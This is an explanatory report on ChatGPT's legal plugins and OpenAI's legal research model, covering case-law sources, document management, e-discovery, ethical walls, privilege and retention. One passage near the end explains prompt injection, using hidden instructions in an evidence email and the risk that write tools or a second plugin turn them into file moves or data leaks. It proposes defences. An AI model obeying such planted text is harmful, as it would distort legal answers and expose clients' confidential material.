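On the case-law questions, Astra for Law found 24% more of the reference cases, the decisions that a good answer should rely on, than web search did. This figure is also relative, so if web search had found 50 out of 100 reference cases, Astra for Law would have found 62. In its best result on a separate, audited set of questions, it retrieved 54% more of the target passages from the correct opinions. This figure is unrelated to the 54% pass rate.

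Astra for Law had both the index and the legal instructions, so the test can't show how much each contributed. To find out, OpenAI would have to run the model with the index but without the instructions. The case-law results point to the index, since instructions alone can't supply a missing court opinion, but this inference can't replace that comparison.

The comparison did not include the vendors' plugins, so a firm that adds CourtListener or Descrybe to the general model can't assume that its answers will improve by 15 points. CourtListener's plugin reaches much of the same case law as the index, but the model searches it with different tools and may get different results.

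The later results also come from OpenAI, which released an updated Astra for Law on 17 November. In its announcement, the company said the new version came first on Harvey LAB-AA, which covers 24 areas of law. It also called the new version a "top performer" on the Legal Research Bench and on LAB: USCL, a test of brief writing, though that term does not necessarily mean first place. The 54.0% score belongs to the September version.

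The first of these benchmarks has Harvey's name on it, and Harvey developed the brief-writing test with a company called Grubel. Harvey is also one of OpenAI's customers for Astra for Law. Vals AI's benchmark is the better one to watch because Vals AI doesn't sell a legal assistant built on the model, though Harvey's involvement doesn't make the other scores wrong.

### CourtListener's opinions, filings and alerts

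The CourtListener plugin gives access to more kinds of court data than OpenAI's index, but apparently not to legislation. Dahlberg lists case law, federal court filings, citation networks, oral argument transcripts and alerts. A lawyer who uses the plugin with the general model can ask how courts have read a section of the Clean Air Act, but has to get the section's current text elsewhere, because court decisions may quote an older version.

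The filings come from the RECAP Archive. Federal courts sell access to their dockets and filings through PACER, usually for ten cents a page. When a user buys a document, Free Law Project's browser extension, RECAP ("PACER" backwards), copies it to the public archive, where others can read it for free. CourtListener describes the archive as the largest open repository of federal cases, parties, attorneys and documents, according to LawSites' *Two Legal Research Providers Launch MCP Integrations with Claude* (2026).

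The archive's coverage is uneven because it depends on other people's purchases. A filing in a famous antitrust case will probably be added quickly, while a motion in an ordinary contract dispute may never be. Free Law Project also collects docket entries from feeds that many federal courts publish, so an entry can appear without the document it describes. ChatGPT could then report that a defendant had moved to dismiss the case and when, but it couldn't read the motion.

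The archive's copy of a docket may be a few days old, which matters most when a lawyer wants to rely on something not having happened. For example, if ChatGPT finds no answer from the defendant on the docket, the lawyer might ask for a default judgment, which a court can enter against a party that fails to respond. The lawyer should check PACER itself before asking for one.

Free Law Project suggests using the citation network to trace a doctrine from its origins to the present, or to study how legal language has changed. A researcher can do this by hand, opening one case after another, but an AI model can follow many more links in the same time.

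Dahlberg's most ambitious example is asking the assistant to find and summarise every circuit split on a doctrine. A circuit split is a disagreement between federal appeals courts in different regions, which the Supreme Court often takes cases to resolve. The plugin can help find splits, particularly where a court openly declines to follow another. Finding every split is harder, because two courts may apply incompatible rules without mentioning each other, and the model would have to read both lines of cases to notice. A lawyer can read the linked opinions to confirm each split that ChatGPT reports, but not to find any it missed.

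The oral argument material consists of recordings and transcripts from federal appeals courts. A lawyer preparing to appear before the same panel may want to know which concerns the judges raised in their questions last time. According to LawSites, CourtListener's server also includes biographical and financial disclosure data on federal judges. A lawyer could use the disclosures to check whether a judge owned shares in one of the parties.

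CourtListener alerts continue after the ChatGPT conversation ends. A team following dozens of cases can ask to be notified whenever one of them cites a particular decision. CourtListener then checks new filings without the team having to ask ChatGPT again.

O'Diah explains that the plugin uses the account holder's own API access, so CourtListener's rate limits cap how many requests it can make in a given period. Free Law Project doubled the limits for everyone until 1 October to celebrate the launch, after a similar offer in July.

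An AI assistant reaches the limits sooner than a person does. Looking up one case takes a handful of requests, but ChatGPT may make dozens to answer one question if it searches for a doctrine, opens 20 opinions and checks how later cases treated each one. A litigation team that uses the plugin all day will probably notice the limits, while a solo lawyer who checks an occasional brief may never notice them. The same allowance covers everything that uses the account's API access, so a firm that already runs its own software on CourtListener data could use it up before anyone opens ChatGPT.

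### Descrybe and UniCourt

Descrybe's plugin also provides US primary law, which the company has prepared for AI systems. Descrybe announced in July that the plugin has more than 300 million structured records, so software can read the court, the date, the legal issue and other parts of a record separately instead of searching through a page of text.

Descrybe did much of this preparation with OpenAI's models, using them to process more than 500 billion tokens to classify, structure, summarise and analyse the material. That is an average of about 1,700 tokens per record, or roughly 1,250 words. Many judicial opinions are several times as long, so most records are probably shorter than an opinion, or else the models read only part of the collection. Either way, the 300 million records can't be compared directly with the 230 million URLs in OpenAI's index.

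The preparation can save a lawyer time, but it can also introduce errors. If one OpenAI model misread a holding when it wrote a summary, another may repeat the mistake when it answers a question from that summary. Human editors can misread cases too, so lawyers should open the opinion and read the passage whether a person or a model wrote the summary. Kara Peterson, Descrybe's chief executive, promises research "grounded in sources users can actually check".

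UniCourt calls its product a legal research plugin, but its main business is collecting dockets from federal and state courts and selling them as data about cases, parties, lawyers and judges. A company might use the data to find out how often a supplier has been sued, and a law firm might use it to see which lawyers usually appear before a certain judge. If the plugin gives access to the whole collection, it would be one of the more important on the list, since the RECAP Archive contains only federal filings.

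### Clio's Vincent

Clio became a legal publisher by buying vLex in 2025. vLex had a library of legal materials from more than 100 countries and an AI research assistant called Vincent.

With CourtListener or Descrybe, the lawyer has to describe the client's situation in the question. Vincent can use both the law and the firm's own record of the matter. If a lawyer asks whether it is too late to sue over an accident, Vincent could in principle find the limitation period in the statute and the date of the accident in the file.

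The Clio statement that Ambrogi quotes doesn't name the countries whose law is available in Codex, and some of vLex's licences with courts and publishers may not cover an outside AI product. A firm that wants to use Vincent for Spanish or Canadian case law should first test it on a few cases its lawyers already know.

### Thomson Reuters: HighQ, CoCounsel and Westlaw

Riley describes two links between ChatGPT and Thomson Reuters products, one to HighQ and one, in preview, to CoCounsel Legal. Both are narrower than the ability to search Westlaw, which readers could easily infer from OpenAI's announcement because it names Thomson Reuters, Westlaw's owner.

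HighQ is Thomson Reuters' file-sharing software, not a legal research database. LawSites' *Thomson Reuters Opens Early Access to the Next Generation of CoCounsel Legal* (2026) lists it with iManage and NetDocuments among the products that CoCounsel Legal will connect to. Through the HighQ link, ChatGPT could identify which documents are still outstanding in an acquisition. There is no sign that it could also retrieve a Westlaw headnote or check KeyCite, Westlaw's citator, for whether a later court has overruled a case.

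CoCounsel Legal is the product that uses Westlaw. In its August release, Thomson Reuters (2026) describes it as an AI system for legal research and drafting that uses material from Westlaw and from Practical Law, the company's collection of practice guides and model documents. One feature, Westlaw Brief Builder, includes KeyCite and proposes arguments and supporting authority for a first draft. Another, Deep Research Verify, checks whether an authority supports the specific statement a lawyer cites it for, which CourtListener's citation lookup doesn't do.

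Claude users could already use CoCounsel Legal in August. They receive "cited, traceable work product" based on Westlaw, Practical Law and their organisation's own knowledge. If the ChatGPT connector works the same way, a lawyer will send CoCounsel a research task and get back a finished answer with citations. CoCounsel would search Westlaw and select what to return, and ChatGPT would receive only the result, without direct access to the database.

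The research would also depend on two AI systems. ChatGPT would write the request, and CoCounsel, which Thomson Reuters built with Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, would do the research. If ChatGPT didn't mention that Texas law governs the contract, CoCounsel could produce a careful, well-cited answer about New York law. Lawyers who use the connector should check the request ChatGPT sent as well as the answer.

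Brief Builder uses KeyCite in CoCounsel, but that doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT can use it through the connector, so a firm that needs it there should ask Thomson Reuters.

### Services for people without a lawyer

LegalZoom and Courtroom5 both serve the public. LegalZoom mostly helps people form a company, register a trademark or write a will. Courtroom5 is for people who are already in a lawsuit and have to represent themselves. They need to know what to file, when to file it, and how to respond to the other side's filings.

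These people can probably use CourtListener's plugin despite the ChatGPT Enterprise label, since it has a page on the ordinary ChatGPT website, as Courtroom5's does. Michael Lissner, who runs Free Law Project, welcomed the launch because millions of people already ask ChatGPT legal questions.

Even users who can access the plugin have to know it exists. Someone who types "my landlord wants me out by Friday" into ChatGPT may get an answer from the model's training and a web search rather than the plugin. Lawyers hear about plugins from vendors and the trade press, but a tenant probably won't think to look for one.

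LawSites' *On LawNext Legal Research for Everyone Inside the CourtListener Claude Partnership* (2026) argued that connecting Claude to CourtListener lets anyone with a legal problem get authoritative legal materials, with much less risk than from a general assistant alone. The connection does reduce the risk of invented cases. Anthropic also lists people who represent themselves among those who would benefit from CourtListener.

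But these people often need practical information more than case law. A tenant with five days to respond needs the right form, the court's address and the phone number of a legal aid office that takes eviction cases, none of which are in appeals court opinions. The tenant's best defence may also be in a city ordinance, and the descriptions of OpenAI's index and CourtListener's plugin don't mention local ordinances.

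Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures tested 23 AI models as a first guide for people with civil legal problems. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) reported in November that the models met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for directing users to local services, though they did better at explaining the law. A plugin that adds more legal sources would strengthen what the models already do fairly well. An up-to-date directory of legal aid offices, court help desks and their opening hours might help users more, though it would be tedious to build and hard to maintain.

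### Citators, treatises and other gaps

The three dominant commercial citators in US legal research are KeyCite, Shepard's from LexisNexis, and BCite from Bloomberg Law. Neither LexisNexis nor Bloomberg Law is among the 18 vendors identified so far. This is weak evidence that neither company has a plugin, because several of OpenAI's 26 plugins still have no confirmed name, but a firm can't count on finding Shepard's in ChatGPT.

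| Tool | Owner | Known route from ChatGPT at the launch |
|---|---|---|
| KeyCite | Thomson Reuters | Perhaps through the CoCounsel Legal connector, then in preview |
| Shepard's | LexisNexis | None identified |
| BCite | Bloomberg Law | None identified |
| Treatment analysis | Descrybe | Descrybe's plugin |
| Citation network | Free Law Project | CourtListener's plugin, which finds the citing cases but leaves the user to judge their effect |

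OpenAI's index contains later decisions, so Astra for Law can look for one that overruled an earlier case. This should work well if the later court explicitly overruled the case by name. The search is harder when a court rejects an old decision's reasoning without citing it, or when a legislature changes the statute the decision relied on. Commercial citators can miss these changes too, but their editors and software examine each new decision for its effect on older ones, while a model that searches only when someone asks has to find the connection again each time.

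Someone still has to read the cases even with a citator. A red flag in KeyCite means a decision is no longer good law on at least one point, which may not be the point the lawyer needs. If a plugin passed only the flag to ChatGPT, the model might discard a case that is still good law on the relevant issue. A useful result would include the later decision and the passage that caused the flag.

The index also lacks treatises, as all five kinds of material in Riley's description are primary law. A treatise on insurance law covers the majority rule, its exceptions and which states disagree, often after decades of revision by experts. A model with only the cases has to work this out from whichever decisions its search returns. CoCounsel's access to Practical Law would help with practical questions, but a practice guide doesn't replace a full treatise.

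The shortage of state trial court data affects far more people. State courts handle well over 90% of US court cases, including nearly all evictions, divorces and debt claims. The RECAP Archive doesn't cover them, and Riley's description of the index doesn't mention dockets. UniCourt and Trellis may fill part of this gap. Trellis's ChatGPT plugin came out in August, before the launch. Coverage will probably vary by county, because some state courts put their records online and others still expect people to visit the clerk's office.

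There are far fewer options for law outside the United States. OpenAI's index, Descrybe's plugin and CourtListener's court data all cover US law. By August, Thomson Reuters had released the new CoCounsel Legal only in the United States, with Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia to follow later in the year. An English solicitor would probably do best to start with Vincent because of vLex's international library, but would have to use Vincent through Codex.

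## Law firm files, case evidence and contracts

Court decisions and statutes are public, so the research plugins mainly make them easier for lawyers to find. Nine other vendors have plugins for the private records of law firms and companies.

| Vendor | What the plugin opens | Read or write | Vendor product the user needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| iManage | Client documents | Reads; writes if an administrator allows it | iManage Work |
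| NetDocuments | Client documents | Reads; may also save files | ndMAX Enterprise, a higher tier |
| DeepJudge | A firm's internal documents | Reads | DeepJudge |
| Litera | A firm's experience, relationships and people | Reads | Foundation Cloud |
| Intapp | Client and business records | Reads and writes | Intapp Celeste |
| Laurel | Time entries and activities | Reads | Laurel |
| Ironclad | Contracts and approval workflows | Reads | Ironclad |
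| Everlaw | Case evidence | Reads; may also upload files | Everlaw, with access to a project |
| Relativity | Workspaces, access rights and usage, but not evidence | Reads and writes | Relativity aiR |

The main evidence for DeepJudge, Intapp, Laurel and Ironclad is Ambrogi's one-sentence descriptions, which include neither a price nor a required plan. The data in these products belongs to the vendors' customers, so a user almost certainly needs an account. Everlaw, Relativity and Litera announced their plugins for ChatGPT Enterprise.

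### Client documents

iManage Work is a document management system. iManage's *Read tools* lists the operations that an AI assistant can carry out in it. The most important is `fetch`, which downloads a document and returns its text. Other tools search the names and contents of documents, list what is in a folder, and return a document's version history. A lawyer could ask ChatGPT for the firm's latest agreement with a supplier, find out who last changed it, and compare it with the version before.

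`fetch` can read only the first million characters of a document, roughly 170,000 words. Few contracts are that long, but a file containing all the closing documents from a large deal may be. If ChatGPT reports that such a file has no arbitration clause, there may still be one in the part it couldn't read.

iManage added write tools in August. There are seven, which among other things create workspaces and folders, edit a document's details, move documents and upload new ones. In its announcement of the ChatGPT plugin, iManage gave the example of filing a draft into the correct matter. But according to iManage's *Adding MCP connectors for ChatGPT*, only the read tools are available by default. A firm that installs the plugin and tries that example will probably find that it doesn't work until an administrator grants permission.

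According to the announcement, users would also be able to save revised work as a new version and keep the original. However, the upload tool creates a new document, and none of the seven write tools adds a version to an existing one. Unless the plugin has another way to add versions, a revised contract would be saved as a separate document in the folder, and a colleague could easily open the wrong one.

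Moving a document can also change who may read it. By default, the document takes on the security settings of its new folder, so a confidential draft becomes available to the whole firm if ChatGPT files it in a folder that everyone can open. iManage keeps a list of moves made with this tool and shows which ones the user can undo. The list doesn't include other changes, such as creating a workspace.

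A firm's administrator can block one AI assistant, give another read-only access, or create a policy that allows only one tool, such as `fetch`, according to iManage's *Managing and adding MCP access policies*. In September, iManage cut the default life of a refresh token, the credential that keeps an assistant connected without a new sign-in, from 365 days to seven. The new default applies when a firm adds the service, so firms that added it earlier should check their setting.

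iManage assures administrators that "your data never leaves iManage". The original document does stay there, but `fetch` sends a copy of its text to the assistant, and with ChatGPT that means to OpenAI. The assurance is true of the files and false of the words in them. Before administrators can change these settings, they have to accept a disclaimer, which iManage's *Configuring MCP settings* describes as covering the customer's responsibility for choosing AI assistants, handling data and checking output.

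At the launch, NetDocuments described its plugin as a way to "discover and activate" the product within ChatGPT. NetDocuments' *AI & MCP Integrations* describes a much broader connection, which lets ChatGPT search the firm's repository, retrieve documents and use them in its answers. The documents stay in NetDocuments, which sends the relevant content to ChatGPT as text. The firm's own contract with OpenAI then governs what happens to that text.

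The September plugin probably uses this connection, in which case only customers with the ndMAX Enterprise tier will get the full benefit. Other customers have a document picker, which lets a lawyer choose the files the AI system reads and load them into an approved application. With the Enterprise tier, the model runs its own searches and may open a dozen documents the lawyer hadn't considered. This is useful when searching for precedents but less desirable in a sensitive matter.

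NetDocuments also advertises saving AI-generated work to the correct matter, but its description of the ChatGPT connection covers only searching and reading. A firm that wants ChatGPT to file documents should ask NetDocuments for a demonstration.

NetDocuments also claims that its map of the relationships between matters, documents and people improves the AI model's answers. In a benchmark that changed only the context the model could reach, the cost per correct answer fell by 48%. NetDocuments both ran the benchmark and sells the map, and a firm's savings would depend on how well it has organised its files.

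### A firm's past work and expertise

DeepJudge searches across a firm's internal documents for lawyers who don't know where to look, whereas document management systems are good at finding a file when the lawyer knows roughly where it is. Its plugin lets ChatGPT search those documents, retrieve the source content and run search tasks. DeepJudge's *Legal AI that starts with everything you know* gives the example of finding out whether the opposing lawyers ever agreed to a certain point in a past negotiation, a question an associate might otherwise email to the whole department.

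This search is also sensitive because what the other side conceded in an earlier deal may be confidential to the client in that deal. A firm can usually draw on its general experience for a new client, but it can't disclose one client's secrets to help another. A search tool will find the concession whether or not it is confidential, so the lawyer has to decide whether to use it.

Litera's plugin answers questions about the law firm using it. LawFuel suggests asking ChatGPT who handled the firm's most relevant pharmaceutical patent disputes, or what experience to include in a pitch to a prospective client. Litera's Foundation product holds this information and is used by more than 300 law firms.

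Although a lawyer who asks ChatGPT for an agreement and gets the wrong one will notice on opening it, omissions from a list are harder to spot. If a partner asks for the firm's five best patent cases, a list without the strongest one looks as convincing as a complete list. ChatGPT can't find a case that nobody entered in the firm's records. A pitch can also disclose too much, since some clients don't allow a firm to name them or describe their matters.

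### Business records, time entries and contracts

Ambrogi doesn't specify which records the Intapp Celeste plugin can create and update, and the risk depends heavily on which ones they are. Intapp's products for law firms include software for checking conflicts of interest and maintaining ethical walls. If ChatGPT adds a wrong phone number to a contact, somebody will correct it, but if it enters the wrong name for a prospective client, a conflict check could miss that the firm already represents the other side. A firm should find out which parts of Intapp the plugin can change before it lets anyone use it.

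With Laurel's plugin, a partner could ask ChatGPT how many hours the team has spent on a case this month and have it compare the total with the budget. Ambrogi describes only retrieval, so ChatGPT may not be able to correct a time entry. Lawyers often black out descriptions of their work before showing a bill to a court or an opponent, and they should be as careful with them in ChatGPT.

With the Ironclad plugin, ChatGPT can search a company's signed contracts and its workflows for new ones. Someone in the legal department could ask which sales agreements are waiting for the finance director. This simple use is probably common because it replaces a round of emails.

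Many of the contracts a company stores in Ironclad also have confidentiality clauses that limit who may see their terms. Most of these clauses allow disclosure to professional advisers, and many allow it to service providers that accept similar obligations, but the wording varies. A company with 10,000 contracts is unlikely to have checked whether each one allows it to send the text to OpenAI.

### Case evidence

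Everlaw and Relativity sell similar e-discovery software, but Everlaw's plugin gives ChatGPT access to the evidence, while Relativity keeps the evidence in its own product and lets ChatGPT do the administrative work around it.

Everlaw's plugin lets users search and analyse case documents, identify the main people involved, build timelines, and ask about usage and billing. In its release, Everlaw contrasts the plugin with AI connections that only handle administrative functions, and presents it as a way to avoid copying files into a separate system. The evidence stays in Everlaw in that sense, but the text that ChatGPT reads goes to OpenAI, as with iManage.

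Everlaw's connection was read-only in June, when Everlaw explained how to use it with Claude. The company's current developer reference also lists tools for uploading files and creating databases, but it covers the whole server, so the ChatGPT plugin may not include them. A firm that gets the upload tool should use it with care, because Everlaw fetches the file from a public link that requires no sign-in, and anyone who obtains the link can read the file. Once uploaded, the file is accessible to all full projects in the same database.

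On 16 September, one day before the launch, Relativity renamed its main platform from RelativityOne to Relativity aiR, to bring the platform and its AI functions under one name, according to Relativity's *Newsroom*. The next day's headline was that Relativity aiR now integrated with OpenAI. A lawyer who knew aiR as the company's AI document review tools could easily conclude that those tools now worked in ChatGPT.

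Relativity's *The Model Context Protocol* describes using the connection for tasks such as setting up workspaces, managing access and reporting on usage. The analysis of evidence remains in aiR. The company cites the legal and data risks of moving sensitive material as a reason, though it also has a commercial interest in keeping the analysis in its own product. In *Making Administration Conversational with the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Wehbi explains that Relativity deliberately began with administration and expects the connection to cover more of a case over time.

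Before review can begin on a new case, someone has to create records for the client and the matter, set up a workspace and give the right people access. Wehbi describes doing all of this with a single prompt on a Friday night. An administrator can also ask which workspaces a departing contractor can open, instead of combining several reports to find out.

Relativity's plugin leaves the evidence alone, but it can change who is allowed to see it. A mistake by ChatGPT in Relativity could open a workspace to a team that shouldn't have access, whereas a mistake in Everlaw might give one lawyer a wrong answer. Relativity records every action in its audit log under the user's name, so the firm can find out afterwards who made the change.

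According to Relativity's *Microsoft Copilot* (2026), the server can ask for confirmation before it creates, edits or deletes something, but only if the AI assistant supports this. Otherwise the change takes effect at once, and Relativity describes such changes as permanent. Before giving ChatGPT write access, a firm should test whether the server asks for confirmation, preferably in a workspace with nothing important in it.

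### Asking for the state of a case

Suppose a litigator is defending a food company in a lawsuit over contaminated products, and her firm keeps the evidence in Everlaw. She asks ChatGPT, "Where do we stand in the Harbor Foods case?"

She has already signed in to Everlaw and approved the connection. For Claude, an Everlaw administrator in her organisation must first turn on a setting that allows such connections, and ChatGPT probably needs the same setting. Her approval covers certain kinds of access, called scopes. Reading documents and uploading files fall under different scopes, so a connection can allow one without the other.

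ChatGPT first gets from Everlaw a list of the projects she can open. If Harbor Foods isn't on the list, ChatGPT can't continue, and she can't tell from the list whether the project has another name or she lacks permission.

If the project is there, the model has to interpret "where do we stand." Everlaw's tools can count the documents assigned to reviewers but not yet reviewed, break down the rest by the reviewers' markings, and list the productions (the sets of documents prepared for the other side). ChatGPT might report that the project holds 48,000 documents, 6,200 still need review, and the firm has made two productions.

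She then asks whether any unreviewed documents show that a supplier warned the company. ChatGPT can check how the supplier's name appears in the email fields, because a search for "Jon Miller" may miss messages from "Miller, Jonathan". ChatGPT then runs a search, and Everlaw returns the number of matching documents and an identifier for retrieving them.

Without a narrower search, ChatGPT would have too much to read. Everlaw lists at most 200 documents per request, so ChatGPT would need 31 requests to list all 6,200. If each document averaged 1,000 tokens, their text would come to 6.2 million tokens, nearly seven times what GPT-6 Astra can take in at once. Everlaw also limits how often a user can call tools and how many they can call at the same time.

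ChatGPT can instead pass the question to Deep Dive, Everlaw's own AI search, which looks through the whole project or a chosen set of documents and returns quotations with links. ChatGPT would then write its answer from those findings, so it would probably miss the warning if Deep Dive did.

The answer links to the documents in Everlaw, where the litigator can check each quotation, but she can't check a negative answer this way. If the model reports that it found no warning from the supplier, there may have been none, the supplier may have given it by phone, or the model may have searched for "contamination" when the email said "the smell in tank four".

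The answer also leaves out most of what a client would mean by the state of the case. Everlaw holds the evidence, but ChatGPT would need the court's docket to find the next hearing, the firm's files to find the latest settlement offer, and the lawyer to tell it how the judge reacted last week.

### How permission-bound access works

With permission-bound access, an AI assistant acts as the signed-in user and can reach only what that person could open in the vendor's own software. iManage, NetDocuments, Everlaw and Relativity all describe their connections roughly this way. Everlaw applies the same limit to actions, so an assistant can't upload files for a user who isn't allowed to upload them on its website.

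This improves on uploading an exported folder without its permissions. It also avoids a shared firm-wide account, which would let a trainee ask ChatGPT for the managing partner's files.

Limiting an assistant to its user's permissions gives little protection when the user is a system administrator, who can open or change almost anything. Relativity requires people who connect through Microsoft Copilot to be system administrators, and it may require the same with ChatGPT.

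The check also covers only whether a person may open a record, not where the text goes afterwards, whether the client has agreed, or whether the text is trustworthy.

Ethical walls are the case that permission-bound access handles best. If a firm has barred a lawyer from a matter in NetDocuments, the system applies the bar before it returns anything, so ChatGPT receives none of the matter's documents. But the wall has to exist in every connected product. A firm may block the lawyer in its document system and forget that Litera lists the matter in its experience records, or that Laurel has six months of time entries describing the work. ChatGPT can search all of these products to answer one question, whereas a person would have had to search each one separately.

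A wall can also go up too late to keep information from a lawyer. If a lawyer has ChatGPT summarise a client's acquisition plans on Monday, and the firm moves the lawyer to another team and puts up a wall on Tuesday, the plugin will refuse to return the documents from then on. But Monday's conversation, including the summary, stays in the lawyer's ChatGPT history unless someone deletes it.

A client's ban on AI is harder to enforce. Large companies often send their law firms written terms of engagement, and some forbid using AI on their work without approval. The lawyers on a matter are allowed to open its documents, so the permission check lets ChatGPT open them too. The iManage policies apply to AI assistants, tools, users and groups, and none of the settings iManage describes applies to a single matter. The firm could block ChatGPT for everyone who works for that client, but those lawyers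 would also lose it on all their other matters.

NetDocuments may offer a better way to keep a client's documents out of ChatGPT. It applies data loss prevention rules, which stop certain content from leaving a system, to every request from an AI assistant. If a firm can write such a rule for one client's documents, it can keep ChatGPT from reaching them without restricting its lawyers' access. This is worth testing before a firm relies on it, and someone at the firm still has to read each client's terms and set up the rule.

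Courts issue protective orders to limit who may see sensitive evidence, such as a competitor's pricing or a patient's records. An order typically lists the permitted recipients, including the lawyers, their experts and litigation support companies. Everlaw usually qualifies as a litigation support company. Whether OpenAI does depends on the order's wording, and older orders rarely provide for a second company that processes the text. A litigator with full permission in Everlaw could therefore breach the order by asking ChatGPT to summarise a document. The safest course is to ask the other side or the court to include AI providers in the order before anyone connects the plugin. Many orders also require the parties to return or destroy the evidence when the case ends, and this would have to include any ChatGPT conversations that quote it.

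The last hard case is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions to the model in a document it will read. A language model receives the user's question and the retrieved document as text in the same conversation, so it can mistake instructions in the document for the user's. An email in the evidence might contain an instruction to describe the sender as uninvolved, written in white on a white background so that a person reading the email wouldn't see it.

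Permissions can't prevent this, because the lawyer is entitled to open the email. The problem is especially awkward in e-discovery because much of the evidence comes from the opposing side or from people under investigation. Few litigants would risk the penalties for planting such text, but the documents may also include spam and phishing messages from strangers.

The damage depends on what else ChatGPT can do in the same conversation. With a read-only plugin, the hidden text can distort an answer. With write tools, the text might get the model to move a file or change the file's security settings. If a second plugin is active, the model could put confidential text into a query to another company's server. A cautious firm would connect only the evidence plugin when working on evidence, leave the write tools off, and have a person approve any action that sends data elsewhere.

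### Lawyers' duties and privilege

A lawyer can breach professional duties even if vendors keep every promise about permissions. For guidance, American lawyers usually start with the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, which applies the existing rules on confidentiality, competence, supervision and other duties to generative AI.

The opinion is strictest about self-learning tools, which may use what one person enters to improve the answers that others get. A lawyer needs the client's informed consent before putting confidential information into such a tool, and a standard sentence in an engagement letter isn't enough. For any tool, lawyers should understand how the provider uses and protects the data, and they can read the terms or ask an expert to find out. They must also disclose their use of AI if the client asks or the terms of engagement require it.

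Oregon's state bar took a similar approach in 2025. Its Formal Opinion 2025-205 distinguishes open tools, which may share or learn from a lawyer's input, from closed tools, whose providers agree to keep it secure. Under both opinions, a plugin in a business version of ChatGPT is easier to justify than one in a personal account. Neither opinion treats the vendor's permission check as a substitute for reading the contract with the AI provider.

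Lawyers have a professional duty of confidentiality. Attorney-client privilege is a separate rule of evidence, and a client can lose the privilege by sharing a communication with outsiders. US law also protects material prepared for a lawsuit, called work product. Sharing work product with an outsider usually ends that protection only if it makes the material likely to reach an opponent.

Two federal rulings from February 2026 show that protection for a litigant's chatbot use depends on the circumstances. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff in New York held that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection covered a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude about his case. The defendant had used a consumer version without instructions from his lawyers, and under its privacy terms he couldn't reasonably expect confidentiality. Rakoff suggested that the result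 might have been different if the lawyers had told him to use it. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a self-represented plaintiff hand over material about her use of ChatGPT. The judge treated the material as work product and the chatbot as a tool, so using it did not amount to disclosure to an opponent.

Neither case involved a law firm with a business account, and neither ruling binds other courts. Law firms have long stored privileged documents with outside hosting and e-discovery companies without losing the privilege, provided those companies keep the documents confidential. A firm could reasonably argue that OpenAI is in the same position under a business contract. The greater danger is probably that clients will paste privileged advice into personal ChatGPT accounts, because their situation would be much closer to Heppner's than to a law firm's.

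### What OpenAI keeps

By default, OpenAI doesn't train its models on data from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or the API. On personal plans, it may use conversations for training unless the user opts out. Text that a plugin returns becomes part of the conversation, so a lawyer's choice of account affects whether OpenAI may train on a client's documents.

Vendors may not be able to control which type of account customers connect. Relativity's *Anthropic Claude* (2026) warns customers that connecting an assistant gives a third party access to their Relativity system, and that free Claude accounts may allow training on conversations. Relativity's server doesn't require a particular type of account, and the company tells customers to set their own policy. A firm that permits the iManage plugin in its ChatGPT Enterprise workspace should likewise make sure that lawyers can't also connect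 iManage to their personal accounts.

OpenAI's zero data retention doesn't extend to plugins in ChatGPT. In ChatGPT Enterprise, administrators decide how long to keep conversations, and OpenAI removes deleted ones within 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. In May 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, as evidence in a copyright lawsuit brought by *The New York Times*. The order applied to conversations that consumers had deleted but not to ChatGPT Enterprise, and the obligation to keep new conversations ended that September.

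A firm therefore has to manage two retention periods, one for iManage and one for ChatGPT. If it destroys a former client's file in iManage after seven years, passages from that file may remain in ChatGPT conversations, where nobody has labelled them with the client's name.

Those conversations can also become evidence. Relativity (2026) can collect prompts and responses from a company's ChatGPT workspace and convert them into its short-message format, so reviewers can read them like any other chat. An in-house lawyer who asks ChatGPT for the weakest point in the company's defence has a good claim to protection for the answer. But during discovery, someone on the company's side has to find that conversation among thousands of others and withhold it before the rest go to the opponent.

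## The same vendors on Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot

Most of the vendors with ChatGPT plugins also connect their products to other AI assistants, a practice economists call multihoming. The opposite is exclusivity, where a company agrees to supply only one platform, permanently or for a set period. A vendor that appears on a single platform hasn't necessarily agreed to exclusivity, since it may just not have built the other connections yet.

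Of the 18 vendors identified so far, 14 were also partners in a legal product that Anthropic, Google or Microsoft launched in 2026. Seven were partners in all three.

### Three rival legal products

Anthropic launched Claude for Legal on 12 May. LawSites' *Anthropic Goes All In on Legal* (2026) reported more than 20 new connectors to legal software, along with 12 plugins for particular kinds of legal work.

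Anthropic uses the word "plugin" differently from OpenAI. Its connectors do what OpenAI's plugins do, linking the assistant to a vendor's data, so OpenAI's 26 plugins are best compared with Anthropic's 20-odd connectors. An Anthropic plugin is a bundle of skills and connections to other software, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Deeper Into Legal Work With Claude Updates* (2026) explains. Nine of the 12 plugins cover practice areas such as employment, privacy and litigation. The other three serve law students, legal clinics and people looking for skills that other users have built. Setup for each plugin begins with questions about the legal team's playbook, its risk tolerance and whom to notify about a problem.

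Google Cloud released Gemini Enterprise for Legal in preview on 25 August, with connectors to 11 named legal products, skills for legal tasks, and agents built by other companies. ComplexDiscovery's *Google's legal AI launch is narrower than its connector roster suggests* found that Google gave three different descriptions of the skills that day. Only two tasks appeared in all three: tracking changes in regulation, and answering people who ask a company for the personal data it holds on them. Google called four large law firms launch customers in its press release, but said in its blog that it was "working closely with" them, which could mean they were still helping to design the product.

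Microsoft followed on 15 October with Copilot for Legal, which has more than 20 skills and 25 named partners. Ambrogi considers all four companies' offerings essentially the same: some legal skills, a list of connections to specialist products, and a promise that lawyers can do more without leaving the platform.

### Counting the overlap

In the table, "listed" means the vendor was among the partners named at the rival's launch. The ChatGPT column repeats each vendor's September status.

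| Vendor | ChatGPT or Codex, September | Claude, May | Gemini, August | Microsoft Copilot, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey | Unclear | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Legora | Unclear | Not listed | Listed | Listed |
| iManage | Plugin | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Thomson Reuters | HighQ; CoCounsel Legal in preview | CoCounsel Legal | HighQ | HighQ |
| CourtListener | Plugin | Listed | Listed | Not listed |
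| DeepJudge | Plugin | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |
| Descrybe | Plugin | Listed | Not listed | Listed |
| Everlaw | Plugin | Listed | Listed | Listed |
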